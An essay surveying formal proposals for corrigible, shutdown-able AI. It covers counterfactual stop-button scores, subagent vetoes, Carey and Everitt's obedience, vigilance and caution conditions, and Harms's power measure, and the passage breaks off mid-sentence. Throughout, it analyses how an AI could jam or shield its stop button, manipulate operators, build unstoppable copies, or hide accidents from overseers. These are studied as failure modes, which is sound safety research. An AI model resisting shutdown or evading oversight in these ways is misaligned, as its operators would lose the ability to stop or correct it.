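U = B_s + V_f.

- B is 1 if someone presses the stop button and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, say within a minute, and 0 otherwise.
- V is the score for the AI's ordinary task.
- The subscript s stands for a counterfactual in which a person tries to press the button, and f for one in which nobody does.

To calculate U, the designer needs a causal model, a program that simulates how one event leads to another. She runs it twice with the same AI policy. She holds the variable "a person wants to press the button" at yes throughout the first run and at no throughout the second. Everything else follows its normal course.

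Suppose the crane AI scores 1 for loading 100 containers, a full day's work, and that jamming the button or manipulating the operator takes as long as loading ten containers.

| What the crane AI does | B if she wants to stop it | V if nobody does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads and leaves the button alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jams the button | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Presses the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
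| Provokes her into wanting to press | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Talks her out of wanting to press | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The AI gains nothing by provoking the operator or talking her out of pressing the button, because whatever it does, she wants to press it in the first world and doesn't in the second. Jamming the button would protect the crane only in the second world, where she won't press it. A balancing term removes the same incentives by adjusting the AI's reward, whereas tailcalled leaves the reward alone and sets the operator's wish from outside. Harms later did something similar with the principal's values.

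Unlike the indifference designs, the score also gives the AI a reason to maintain the button. If the cable is fraying and only nine presses in ten get through, B_s falls to 0.9. Mending the cable restores B_s to 1. The AI loads one container fewer as a result, so V_f falls to 0.99, but the total rises from 1.9 to 1.99.

### Side effects of the formula

tailcalled listed several odd consequences. An AI that maximises U never has quite enough certainty that a person who wants to press the button will manage it, because she might trip on the way. So it may build an elaborate system to watch people for signs of the wish and press the button for them. It also has a reason to keep people alive, since the dead can't press anything, but it could do this by keeping them in conditions worse than death. If people like the AI so much that they decide to destroy the button, it has a reason to argue them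 out of it.

The definition also doesn't specify who counts as "a person". If it means anyone at all, the AI can work only while all of humanity agrees to let it. If it means anyone nearby, it is unclear what happens when nobody is nearby.

One of tailcalled's own scenarios is a counterexample. An AI is turning the world into paperclips, people press the button, and it shuts down, but its drones carry on and kill everyone. Both halves of the score are high, because the AI did stop when people wanted it to and would have made plenty of paperclips if they hadn't.

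The two halves also need comparable scales. Suppose a gull has a 5 per cent chance of landing on the button first thing in the morning and stopping the crane for the day. Jamming the button, if it takes no effort, raises V_f by 5 per cent of the value of a day's loading and lowers B_s by 1. With a day's loading worth 1, the crane leaves the button alone. If someone rescales the task so that a day's loading is worth more than 20, the crane jams the button. When a reader raised a similar worry about false alarms, tailcalled agreed that the designer would have to weigh the two scores against each other.

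### A wish that has causes

Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper, replied to *Stop button* with a series of scenarios. In one, an AI's task is going badly and it would like the easy point for being shut down. It considers frightening people into pressing the button but decides not to, because only a wish set from outside counts. In another, the same AI is building a machine to kill everyone because its task requires this. People notice and want to stop it. The AI reasons that their wish doesn't count because it came from what they saw, so it locks the doors and shields the button. Soares couldn't see how an AI could treat people's wish as a reason to shut down without also having a reason to cause or prevent that wish.

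tailcalled answered by describing how training would work. Each practice episode runs the AI's current policy in the model, including whatever it does that would alarm people, and at some point sets their wish to "stop". The AI has no special sense that tells it where a wish came from. It sees only an operator walking towards the button, sometimes just after it has done something alarming. Suppose that in a tenth of the stop episodes she sets off just after the crane has swung a load over a footpath. A crane that shields the button whenever her wish seems to have a cause fails in those episodes, so its B_s is 0.9 when it could have been 1.

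This is a good answer to the Tuesday scenario as long as the practice episodes contain enough such coincidences. But Soares didn't want to rely on training. He argued that training produces general ways of thinking, which an AI can apply to things that training never rewarded. For example, evolution favoured solving problems and enjoying sex, and people combined the two to invent condoms, which evolution never favoured inventing. Soares asked tailcalled to describe what the finished AI would believe and want.

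### A second crane without a button

Soares also pointed out that the AI could build a copy of itself with no stop button, press its own button and leave the copy to carry on with the task. *Stop button* had already acknowledged that the design was "not stable under delegation", but Soares wanted it stated explicitly that the AI gains by delegating.

Suppose the crane can build a second crane, and together they load 150 containers a day. V_f rises to 1.5 and B_s stays at 1, because B only records whether the first crane stops. Connecting the second crane to the button would take as long as loading one container and add nothing to the score. The maximiser therefore leaves the second crane unconnected, which violates the fourth of the 2015 conditions. Later, tailcalled found an even easier trick, in which the AI arranges to start up again and then lets people shut it down.

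tailcalled called delegation the main flaw of the proposal but blamed it on a missing part, a measure of the AI's total effect on the world. A footnote in the post suggests penalising the effects that continue after a press, and adds that the idea isn't thought through. It is reasonable to treat this as a separate problem. But an operator who stops one crane and watches the other carry on has not got what she wanted from a stop button.

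### Testing the operator

The AI that tailcalled had in mind starts out unsure which of the two worlds it is in. It believes that whether people want to stop it depends only on which world it is in, not on its actions, so it watches people to learn which world that is.

Both sides agreed that such an AI would want to find out quickly whether people could want to press the button. Soares suggested that it would test this by frightening them. If they still didn't try to press the button, the AI would conclude that they couldn't want to, and it could ignore the button and do its task. If they did try, it would shut down. This strategy would do better than continually spending effort to prepare for both cases.

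The AI can test the operator by frightening her only if fear can make her press the button sooner. tailcalled realised that the post had mistakenly allowed this by suggesting that people react normally for a while before setting whether they wanted to stop the AI. They should have been unable to want a stop during that time. Soares then took the corrected version to set their wish at the start and again later, and found that the AI would resist an early shutdown in case the second setting came out in its favour. tailcalled replied that the first world should cover every case where someone tries to press the button at some point, and the second world only those where nobody ever does.

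After several more attempts, Soares arrived at a version he couldn't break in 30 seconds, which he called progress. In this version, the AI is certain that its behaviour cannot affect how strongly people want to stop it at any point in the period. Its score is B if that wish ever passes a certain threshold, and V if it never does. The AI therefore has no reason to frighten the operator into wanting to stop it sooner. tailcalled still granted that an AI might trick her into acting on the wish sooner, such as by pretending that the button is about to become unreachable.

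Another reader, Charlie Steiner, expected the AI to destroy the button once it was confident that nobody wanted to use it. Suppose that in the first world the operator is equally likely to press the button in any of the ten hours of a shift. After nine hours without a press, only a tenth of the stop episodes are still undecided, so dismantling the button lowers B_s by at most 0.1. If a part from the button would prevent a breakdown that would lose more than ten containers, the crane takes the part. tailcalled agreed that this would happen if each practice episode covered the AI's whole plan. The AI could instead choose each action as if both worlds were still possible, so that it never concludes that it can do without the button, but tailcalled thought this might cause other problems.

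### When nobody sets the wish

Soares's most serious objection concerns what happens after training. In every training episode, people's wish to stop the AI is independent of what it does, whereas in reality that wish always depends on its behaviour. A capable AI would work out during training that ordinary physics explains everything except a strange force acting on the operators' minds. Once in use, it would notice that the force had gone. Its score depends on which way the force is pushing, and the force would no longer be pushing either way, so the AI might prevent people from shutting it down until the force returned.

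tailcalled made two replies. A neural network that sees a general rule fail in every episode learns an exception to the rule, and needn't wonder why. And an AI that shuts down soon after someone tries to stop it has little time to notice that anything has changed. The second reply is weaker than it looks. An operator who frowns, asks questions and phones her manager has shown that the crane's behaviour affects her, well before she reaches for the button.

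tailcalled did change position on one point, having first argued that real situations would not be unusual as long as training gave them a reasonable probability. A biased coin shows why this is wrong. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely single sequence of 30 tosses is 30 heads. A method that estimates the bias from the tosses works well on almost every other sequence, but on this one it concludes that the coin can never land tails. A situation can therefore be as probable as any other and still break a method that nearly always works.

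Soares accepted that an AI which assumes it can't affect people's wish to stop it has no reason to deceive them about its purposes. He thought the proposal had "the core of a good idea in it", though it didn't make him much more hopeful about a full solution. He compared it with an unpublished idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the 2015 paper. In MIRI's version, the AI doesn't treat a button press as evidence about whether it should stop, but stops anyway. In tailcalled's version, the AI does treat a press as evidence, so it has a reason to keep the button working, but it relies on a false belief that is easier to upset. Soares and tailcalled never agreed on whether training could produce an AI that holds this belief and keeps it.

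Soares remarked that the belief would also let anyone take the AI's money by betting with it on whether people will want to stop it once it starts acting frighteningly. tailcalled thought of a worse bet, in which someone offers the AI $100,000 if it can do something very unsafe without being shut down. The AI assumes that its behaviour won't affect the chance of a shutdown, so it expects the money to be easy to win.

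### From a button to a menu

Stopping is a single yes-or-no decision, and tailcalled wanted to give people control over much more than that. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, written a few weeks after the exchange, tailcalled concluded that Soares's objection was a strong one for anything beyond the stop button. The post first makes the formula more precise. There are many ways to want to stop an AI, such as now or in an hour, so the score averages over them:

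U = E_{s∼S}[B_s] + E_{f∼F}[V_f].

S is a distribution over ways of wanting to stop the AI, F is a distribution over ways of not wanting to, and E is the average.

In the example, an AI orders food for a meetup. Each practice episode has a secret target dish, and people are made to talk about wanting it at random moments and for random reasons. The AI scores points if they get that dish. It learns to listen because what people say is its only evidence about which dish is the target.

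At a real meetup, people object to a dish just after the AI suggests it. This might be a coincidence the first time, but after several times, a better explanation is that they are reacting to the suggestion. If so, the AI learns nothing about the secret dish from their objections and has no reason to respect those objections.

Training does little to prevent this. Suppose that during practice episodes, an objection happens to come right after a suggestion one time in ten. Five such coincidences in a row then have a probability of 1 in 100,000. An AI that ignores people after five in a row loses almost nothing in training, but it might stop listening early in a real meetup. tailcalled concluded that, in general, the hypothetical cases in a score should have the same statistical properties as the real one. If the real situation would be extremely improbable among the hypothetical cases, the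 score hardly affects what the AI does in it.

This problem gets worse as the number of instructions grows. A choice between four dishes needs four hypothetical worlds, but ten successive instructions with four options each need 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the score averages over all of them equally, the sequence people actually give has less than a millionth of the weight. The stop button mostly avoids this problem because the AI only has to shut down at the first sign that the person wants it to, even if she changes her mind afterwards.

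tailcalled considered several repairs. Scoring the AI on its worst case would make it prepare for extreme and unhelpful cases. Making the simulated people react more realistically would let the AI influence their wishes again. A third idea was to let people react realistically but make the AI treat their reactions as fixed whenever it improves its policy. This may never settle down. Suppose people gather wherever the crane worked yesterday, and it works best where they aren't. If it takes their position as given, it moves from the north berth to the south one, finds them there the next day, and moves back, for ever.

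tailcalled later tried to keep the situations realistic by selecting among possible futures. The score becomes

U = Control(people come to want a stop) + Control(they don't),

where Control(C) is the average of B_s plus the average of V_f over futures in which C happens. The model first picks futures where people have ordinary reasons to want a stop, or not to, and only then sets the wish. tailcalled again found the difficulty. Suppose an AI publicly seizes its own stop button and starts mass-producing paperclips. Hardly any future remains in which people see this and don't want to stop it, except perhaps one where a black hole has swallowed the Earth. The AI would then refrain from seizing the button because futures with black holes score badly. That is the right behaviour for an absurd reason, and tailcalled did not trust it.

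### Two subagents with a veto

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) splits the AI into two parts, called *subagents*, and considers whether someone presses the shutdown button instead of whether people want to stop the AI. In the simplest case, the AI acts, someone presses the button or doesn't, and the AI acts again. The first subagent's only goal is to do the task, and it plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed. The second's only goal is to shut down properly, and it plans as if someone will certainly press the button. If the subagents don't agree on an action, the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

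Each subagent is certain whether the button will be pressed, so each agrees that whichever subagent is right should control the AI from then on. The AI therefore does its task if nobody presses the button and shuts down if somebody does. Neither subagent tries to influence the press, because each plans as if nothing could affect it, although Wentworth and Lorell were less sure of this than of their other claims. The veto is meant to address the delegation problem. If the first subagent wants to build a second crane that ignores the button, the second subagent vetoes the plan, because such a crane would be worse for shutdown than doing nothing.

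The main objection is that the AI makes bad bets, because the odds it accepts on the button being pressed depend on each subagent's bargaining power rather than the real odds. Suppose the two subagents have equal power and the AI accepts even odds. The operator already has her hand on the button and is 99 per cent likely to press it. Anyone who can see her hand can bet on a press and win 98 cents on average for every dollar staked. In the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent that knows the real odds and only tries to make money from the other two. He wasn't sure whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

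An earlier design that also set the button had a more dangerous version of this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed it out to Jessica Taylor, who described it in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* and attributed it to the AI's strange beliefs about how a button press relates to what people intend. Suppose the operator wants to stop the AI and will blow it up if the button fails. The AI has to plan for a world in which she wants it stopped but the button stays unpressed. She will bomb it in that world, so it prepares to defend itself. Taylor thought that telling people not to use bombs was a brittle and unrealistic solution.

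Setting the button also removes the reason to protect it. A reader asked whether the second subagent would veto removing the button, and Wentworth confirmed that it wouldn't, because it expects a press whatever happens to the button. The hope is that the first subagent won't bother to remove a button it never expects anyone to press. But the crane might still take a spare part from the button, as Holtman's agent might. Under tailcalled's formula, taking the part would lower B_s.

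Wentworth and Lorell plan to handle richer instructions with one subagent for each possible sequence of them, which again makes the number of subagents a problem. If each of 1,000 subagents has an independent 1 per cent chance of vetoing a plan, only about one plan in 23,000 gets through. One reader replied that subagents for neighbouring shutdown times would want nearly the same thing, so their vetoes wouldn't be independent. The reader who had raised the problem could accept this for the timing of a shutdown, but not for an AI that must be ready to follow instructions as different as building a fusion plant and baking a chocolate cake.

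## Requiring obedience and an informed principal

An AI can follow every instruction perfectly and still do great harm if its principal doesn't notice a problem. tailcalled's formula takes the principal's wish as given and scores how the AI responds to it. Carey and Everitt also consider whether the principal asks for the right thing. They replace the single score with three conditions and call an AI that meets all of them *shutdown instructable*.

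### The shutdown problem

Their model is a chain of five variables, each of which can influence the ones after it:

- D₁ is the AI's first decision, such as whether to manipulate the user.
- H is the human's request. H = 0 is a request to shut down.
- D₂ is the AI's second decision, such as whether to obey.
- S is whether the AI shuts down. S = 0 means that it does, along with any other AIs it has built.
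- U is the human's utility, a number for how much she likes the result. Zero is neutral.

Because D₂ and S are separate, the model can represent an AI that tries to obey but can't, for instance because it has already built a helper that ignores everyone. It can also represent a human who unplugs the AI, which makes D₂ irrelevant. The model includes only one request, but it also applies to any moment in a longer run if D₁ stands for everything the AI did before then.

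### The three conditions

*Obedience* requires that

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

In words, if the request is "shut down", the AI is certain to shut down. The "do" means that the request is set from outside, so the condition also covers requests that the human would never make. Suppose the crane operator presses her button only by day, and the crane would ignore a press at night. The crane is not obedient, even though it has never ignored an actual press. Carey and Everitt call an AI *weakly* shutdown instructable if it meets the other two conditions and never ignores a request that the human actually makes.

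*Vigilance* is a condition on the human:

if E[U | what she observes] < E[U if the AI shuts down | what she observes], then H = 0.

A vigilant operator asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can see, letting the AI continue is worse on average than stopping it. For example, she is vigilant if she presses the button when she sees a load swinging towards a crowded footpath, but not if the crane's AI keeps her talking on the phone and she lets the load pass. She is still vigilant if she presses it more often than necessary. The averages depend on what the AI will actually do, even if she expects something else. The AI has to *ensure* vigilance, which means that under its policy the probability of a lapse is zero.

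*Caution* requires that

E[U if the AI shuts down] ≥ 0.

This closes a loophole. A crane AI could hang a heavy load over the footpath so that the load would fall if the crane stopped. A vigilant operator would then have good reason not to press the button, and the AI would have avoided shutdown by making itself indispensable.

These conditions cover several failures that indifference designs leave out. A crane with a fraying stop cable is not obedient, because some requests won't reach it. A crane that has built a second crane without a stop button is not obedient either, because S = 0 requires both to stop.

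### Why the conditions protect the user

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable AI is *beneficial*, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0. The proof divides everything she might observe into two groups. In the first, continuing is worse than stopping. Because she is vigilant, she asks for shutdown, and the AI obeys, so she gets what stopping would give her. In the second, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Overall, she therefore does at least as well as if the AI always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping gives her an expected utility of at least 0.

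Suppose the operator gains 10 points from a day's loading on nine days out of ten, but loses 50 points on the other day because the crane causes an accident. Stopping the crane always gives her 0 points. If a warning lamp lights up on the bad days, she presses the button on those days and averages 9 points a day.

The proof is correct, but it guarantees her protection only on average. Suppose the AI switches off the lamp to save power. Every day now looks the same to her, and continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. Because this is positive, she counts as vigilant even if she never presses the button. The AI would obey her if she did, and stopping does no harm, so it meets all three conditions while hiding every accident from her. The loss from an accident could be as large as 90 points before she would have to press the button to count as vigilant.

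This is a counterexample to using the conditions as a complete test of corrigibility. Carey and Everitt's claim that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information is therefore too strong, though they do acknowledge that a human can be vigilant with any amount of information, and that knowing more lets her make fewer requests. *Corrigibility Transformation* paraphrases the condition as keeping people informed so that they always request shutdown when it would be beneficial. This paraphrase would rule out the crane with the dark lamp, but it is stricter than the formula.

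The conditions also allow some kinds of manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an AI cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not stop it, because the cure outweighs the manipulation. The conditions also allow an AI to manipulate the human into being vigilant. A crane that frightens its operator into pressing the shutdown button every morning could meet them, although the third of the 2015 conditions forbids giving the AI a reason to do this.

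Caution has a similar gap because it is also an average. If stopping the crane is worth 10 points on each of nine days and −50 on the tenth, the average is 4, so the crane satisfies caution even though nobody can safely stop it on the tenth day.

Soares and colleagues defined corrigibility partly by what an AI attempts to do. Carey and Everitt deliberately based these conditions only on the AI's behaviour and the results, so a tester doesn't need to look inside the AI or assume that it maximises anything.

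### Stopping at the right time without being told

Shutdown instructability requires someone to supervise the AI constantly, so Carey and Everitt also define a weaker property for AIs that have to work unsupervised. An AI is *shutdown aligned* if it is certain to shut down whenever a vigilant human would have to ask it to, whether or not anyone asks. Every shutdown instructable AI is shutdown aligned. Nearly the same proof shows that an AI that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial.

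But a shutdown-aligned AI can take control away from people. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of users like talking to it and half don't. If it keeps talking, a user who likes it gains 1 point and a user who doesn't loses 1. If it shuts down, every user gets 0. The chatbot can also manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want.

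| The chatbot's policy | User dislikes talking to it | User likes talking to it | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | She asks it to stop, and it stops: 0 | She asks it to go on, and it goes on: 1 | ½ |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of what she asks | She asks it to go on, and it stops: 0 | She asks it to stop, and it goes on: 1 | ½ |

Both bots stop for exactly the users who dislike them, so both are shutdown aligned. But the second one ignores every request. It still does what users want because it knows how its manipulation distorts their requests. According to Carey and Everitt, a user who cared only about being obeyed would have an expected utility of −1 with this bot running and 0 if it shut down.

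This trick works only if the AI can find out what the user wants without an honest request. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown aligned AI must be at least weakly shutdown instructable if it sometimes keeps running, its second decision determines whether it shuts down, it is cautious, and it is uncertain about the human's values. It must be uncertain enough that it can't rule out that shutdown is better whenever the human has asked for shutdown or might have failed to ask when she should. An AI in that position can't reliably stop at the right times by guessing, so it has to let her make an accurate request and then follow it. The theorem doesn't apply to the manipulative chatbot because the chatbot can work out the user's values from the distorted request.

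### The link to non-obstruction

Turner wanted corrigibility because he wanted non-obstruction, meaning that the AI makes no goal harder for the principal to reach. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt tested both ideas by changing the human's utility and her behaviour together. For example, a user who comes to like a chatbot may also stop asking it to shut down. A change *preserves vigilance* if the human remains vigilant in every case where she was vigilant before.

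Their theorem is that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance.

One direction follows from the earlier proof. Changing what the human wants doesn't change how the AI would respond to a request, so the AI stays obedient. The human is still vigilant by assumption, so she does at least as well as she would if the AI shut down.

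The proof of the other direction constructs a person whom a flawed AI would harm. Suppose a crane ignores one in a thousand presses of its stop button, and its operator presses the button every day and loses 10,000 points whenever the crane doesn't stop. She loses 10 points a day on average, and would lose nothing if the crane always stopped. However rarely the crane disobeys, a large enough loss makes it worse than a shutdown. If the AI is obedient but allows lapses in her vigilance, the same method works by assigning a large loss to the cases where she should have asked for shutdown and didn't. The definitions therefore require probabilities of exactly 1.

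The theorem is narrower than Turner's idea in two ways. It doesn't cover people who become careless when their goals change, as in Collman's objection, because such changes don't preserve vigilance. It also uses a different baseline, since Turner compares the AI with one that is off, while Carey and Everitt compare it with one that shuts down after its first decision. If the crane begins by demolishing a warehouse and then obeys every request, the warehouse is gone whether or not the crane shuts down after that first decision, so the crane is non-obstructive in their sense. Only caution rules it out, because shutting the crane down now leaves the operator with less than 0.

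### Four algorithms

Carey and Everitt use the conditions to compare three earlier designs with one of their own. The first is utility indifference, which compensates the AI for a shutdown request. It yields a weakly shutdown instructable AI, but only under strong assumptions:

- Any first decision that is best for the task, assuming no shutdown request comes, also ensures vigilance.
- The AI can still obey after such a decision.
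- Every request has some chance of occurring.
- Shutting down is harmless on average under any policy.

The second assumption fails if the AI builds a helper that can't be stopped, and utility indifference gives it no reason to avoid this.

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is the normal reward and R_S penalises the AI for failing to shut down. This has nearly the same form as tailcalled's formula, but it sets the request itself where tailcalled sets the wish behind it. The AI has to prepare for both requests, and S also covers its helpers, so unlike tailcalled's AI it avoids building one that would ignore a shutdown request. Causal indifference makes the AI fully obedient if any policy can be, but Carey and Everitt still have to assume that its best policies are cautious and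 ensure vigilance.

Both designs fail in the following counterexample. Half the time, a user would prefer the AI to shut down. The AI gets a small bonus for manipulating her, and when it does, she fails to ask for shutdown in half of the cases where she wants it. She loses 4 points each time this happens. Neither design gives the AI a reason to change her request, but manipulation still brings the bonus, so the AI manipulates her and then obeys whatever she asks, which makes it obedient but doesn't ensure vigilance. A real chatbot might likewise flatter people because this makes conversations longer, and leave them reluctant to end one.

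Carey and Everitt put the user's expected utility at −¼, compared with 0 for a shutdown. Their printed equations for this example contain an error and give a different figure, but −¼ follows if the AI is worth 1.5 points to her when she wants it running: ½ × 1.5 − ¼ × 4 = −¼. Without manipulation, her expected utility would have been ¾.

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) gives the AI the human's utility as its goal, without telling it what that utility is. The AI learns about her values by watching what she does. Carey and Everitt prove that such an AI is shutdown aligned if it has worked out her values by its second decision, knows everything she observes, can control its own shutdown, and never receives a needless shutdown request. An AI with a false picture of how people behave can fail badly.

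In their counterexample, a user wants one of three options, the first of which is shutdown. Either of the others is worth 1 point if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't. An AI that simply obeys her earns 2/3 of a point on average. It can earn slightly more by manipulating her, but this distorts her request. One kind of person then asks for the next option in the list, and another kind for the previous one. An AI that is confident about which kind it faces will manipulate her and correct for the distortion. If it has guessed wrong, it never gives her the option she wants, and she ends up with about −2/3. (The equations for this example contain slips too, so these numbers follow Carey and Everitt's text.)

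CIRL can also fail without any false beliefs. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied an AI that shares a perfectly rational human's goal but may know things that she doesn't. They found that the AI sometimes avoids shutdown even under the best joint strategy. More communication never lowers their shared payoff, but limited communication can make the AI defer to her less. This is a reason not to use the human's expected benefit as a substitute for control in a formula meant to measure control.

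Carey and Everitt's own algorithm is *constrained optimisation*. It lets the AI maximise any reward, but only among policies that meet all three conditions. If such a policy exists, the policy it chooses is shutdown instructable by definition.

| Algorithm | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak form only, if the AI is still able to stop | Assumed | Assumed |
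| Causal indifference | Secured, if any policy can obey | Assumed | Assumed |
| CIRL | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Constrained optimisation | Required | Required | Required |

### Checking the human as well as the AI

The new algorithm needs the human's utility function as an input, because vigilance and caution both depend on it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this largely defeats the purpose. Anyone who had that function could build an AI that maximises it, and people want corrigible AI because they may get such functions wrong.

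Carey and Everitt therefore suggest ways to approximate these strict conditions. To help people stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, or the AI could learn to explain its consequences. Indifference methods could remove reasons to lie, and tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings might catch lies. Attainable utility preservation could promote caution by favouring small and reversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but someone still has to define shutdown, as Soares and colleagues noted earlier. Carey and Everitt don't show that any of these methods comes close enough to meeting the conditions.

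Vigilance is especially hard to check. A tester has to know what the operator could see on each occasion, what the crane was about to do, and how much she would have minded. Even then, a clean record proves little, because an operator who misses one danger in a hundred still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 dangerous situations without a lapse. The result also applies only to her. Shutdown instructability is a property of an AI and a particular human together, so the same crane may fail with the night operator.

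Nayebi objects that this framework assumes access to an explicit measure of human utility, which limits its practical use. He also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an AI can meet the 2015 conditions that apply to a single round and still leave people worse off on average, or benefit them while violating those conditions. His own agent doesn't need the human's utility function to defer to her. But to prove that it benefits her, he assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's result, so his guarantee also depends on an overseer who asks for shutdown when she should.

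## Averaging over the values a principal might have

Carey and Everitt's conditions depend on the principal's utility function, which nobody knows how to write down. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replaced it with a wide range of values that a principal might have. He published his formula in June 2024 in the essay series that *0. CAST* introduces. The formula measures how much people with these different values could achieve by acting on them, and an AI scores well if it raises that amount without changing what its principal wants. Harms called the formula "assuredly wrong" from the start, and in a later essay he advised discarding it because of an error in a term it subtracts. Its derivation is still worth following because several steps remove a counterexample to a simpler measure.

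### Acting compared with what

Harms starts by measuring power. In his sense, a person has power over some part of the world, which he calls the *domain*, if her values shape it through her choices. The domain could be what she has for dinner, or whether a crane is running.

At first he compared acting with doing nothing. Suppose a queen, Alice, has servants who can read her tastes in her face. If she says anything, they bring her favourite dish, which is worth 80 points to her. If she stays silent, they bring nothing, which is worth 0. By this measure she is powerful, because speaking gets her 80 points more than staying silent. But she would have got the same dish if she had ordered something else or made any other sound, so her choice of action made no difference.

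Harms therefore compares what happens when she acts on her own values with what happens when she acts on somebody else's. In both cases, the rest of the world responds as if the other person's values were hers:

local power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

- v is a value function that the principal might have.
- v′ is another value function, drawn at random from a fixed distribution called Q. Value functions drawn from Q are *sampled values*.
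- d is the outcome if she acts on v while everything else responds as if she had v′.
- d′ is the outcome if she acts on v′ and everything else responds as if she had v′.
- E is the average over all the sampled values v′ and over chance.

The function v rates both outcomes. The servants see the same face in both cases, so only her action can make a difference. Harms describes this as checking whether the world would still look good if her action had been a mistake.

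The power is "local" because it belongs to one set of values in one known environment. Harms fixes the environment because otherwise an AI could pick a random number and use it to decide both what to do and which values to give someone. Anyone who knew her values could then work out the number, and would conclude that she always gets what she wants.

### The queen's dinner

Suppose Alice rates broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80 on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 5 per cent. Her servants ignore her facial expression, but they are clumsy, so they bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 15 per cent.

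Pizza then arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. The first term is

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5.

For the second term, Harms has Q assign each dish a whole number from −100 to 100, with every number equally likely. A person whose values are drawn from Q is equally likely to order any dish, so each dish arrives a third of the time. The average value by Alice's own ratings is (80 + 10 − 50)/3 ≈ 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31.

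| What the servants do | First term | Second term | Local power | What Alice really gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring her order 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 44.5 |
| Always bring her order | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 70 |
| Toss a coin to decide between her order and her face | 41.7 | 13.3 | 28.3 | 75 |
| Always go by her face | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 80 |
| Always bring a wrong dish | −40.5 | 13.3 | −53.8 | −40.5 |

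Harms worked through the clumsy, the perfect, and the mind-reading servants, and the other two rows follow from the same formula. In the last row, the servants bring broccoli when she orders pizza, cake when she orders broccoli, and pizza when she orders cake.

The mind readers give Alice the best dinners but no power, as Harms intended. One reader thought it would be fine for an AI to do what he wanted instead of what he said, as long as it was right about what he wanted. Harms answered that such an AI may be confident that it knows better than its principal, and then it won't stop when she tells it to because it thinks stopping would be bad for her.

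Harms's formula gives the servants who bring the wrong dish a negative score because it takes account of whether she likes the results of her orders. An information measure like the one in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* would not distinguish these servants from the perfect ones.

### Why nobody may influence Q

If v′ were drawn from the AI's real beliefs about what Alice wants, and the AI were certain of her values, v′ would always equal v. The two terms would then be equal, and her power would be 0 however well the servants obeyed. Harms compares this to fatalism, because her choices would no longer count as the result of her having these values rather than others.

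An AI that maximised this version would have a reason to make Alice's values less predictable. Suppose the servants are perfect, and the AI is 90 per cent sure that Alice has her present tastes and thinks that otherwise they could be anything. Her local power is then 0.1 × 56.7 = 5.7. If the AI scrambles her tastes until it is 50 per cent sure, her local power rises to 28.3. If local power is negative, as with the servants who bring the wrong dish, the AI gains by fixing her tastes in place.

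So Harms specifies Q in advance, so that nothing the AI does can change it. A uniform distribution works for three dishes, but there are usually infinitely many possible value functions. He proposes giving more complicated ones less probability, and admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. He also puts all value functions on the same bounded scale, because otherwise those with the largest numbers would dominate the average. But he doesn't stretch each one to fill the scale, because dinner is only part of what Alice cares about and her favourite dish need not be worth the full 100.

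A disadvantage of a fixed Q is that it includes goals no principal has. If "the crane turns left often" is as simple a goal as "the crane stops", a control for left turns may score as many points as a stop button.

### From power to a corrigibility score

Local power belongs to one value function, so Harms next averages it over Q:

power = the average local power when v, too, comes from Q.

If someone's ratings of three dishes are independent and random, she values her favourite at about 50 on average, the middle one at 0 and the worst at −50. Her power is about 42.7 with the perfect servants and 23.5 with the clumsy ones.

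The AI's contribution is the difference it makes:

empowerment(π) = expected power under policy π − expected power under the null policy π₀.

Under the null policy, the AI does nothing. An AI that trains the clumsy servants until they are perfect has an empowerment of 42.7 − 23.5 = 19.2.

Empowerment alone would permit brainwashing. Power is an average over sampled values, so it doesn't matter which values Alice really has, and an AI that could raise her power by completely reshaping her values would do it. Harms therefore multiplies empowerment by a *similarity factor*:

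corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

P(V | π) is the probability of each set of values the principal might really have, given the AI's policy. P(V | π₀) is the same probability given that the AI does nothing. The factor is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they stop overlapping. It uses the real distribution instead of Q because it is meant to protect the values people actually have.

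Harms offers one way to calculate the factor, e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that without the AI there is a 90 per cent chance that Alice loves pizza and a 10 per cent chance that she loves cake. The AI's policy makes the chances equal. Then

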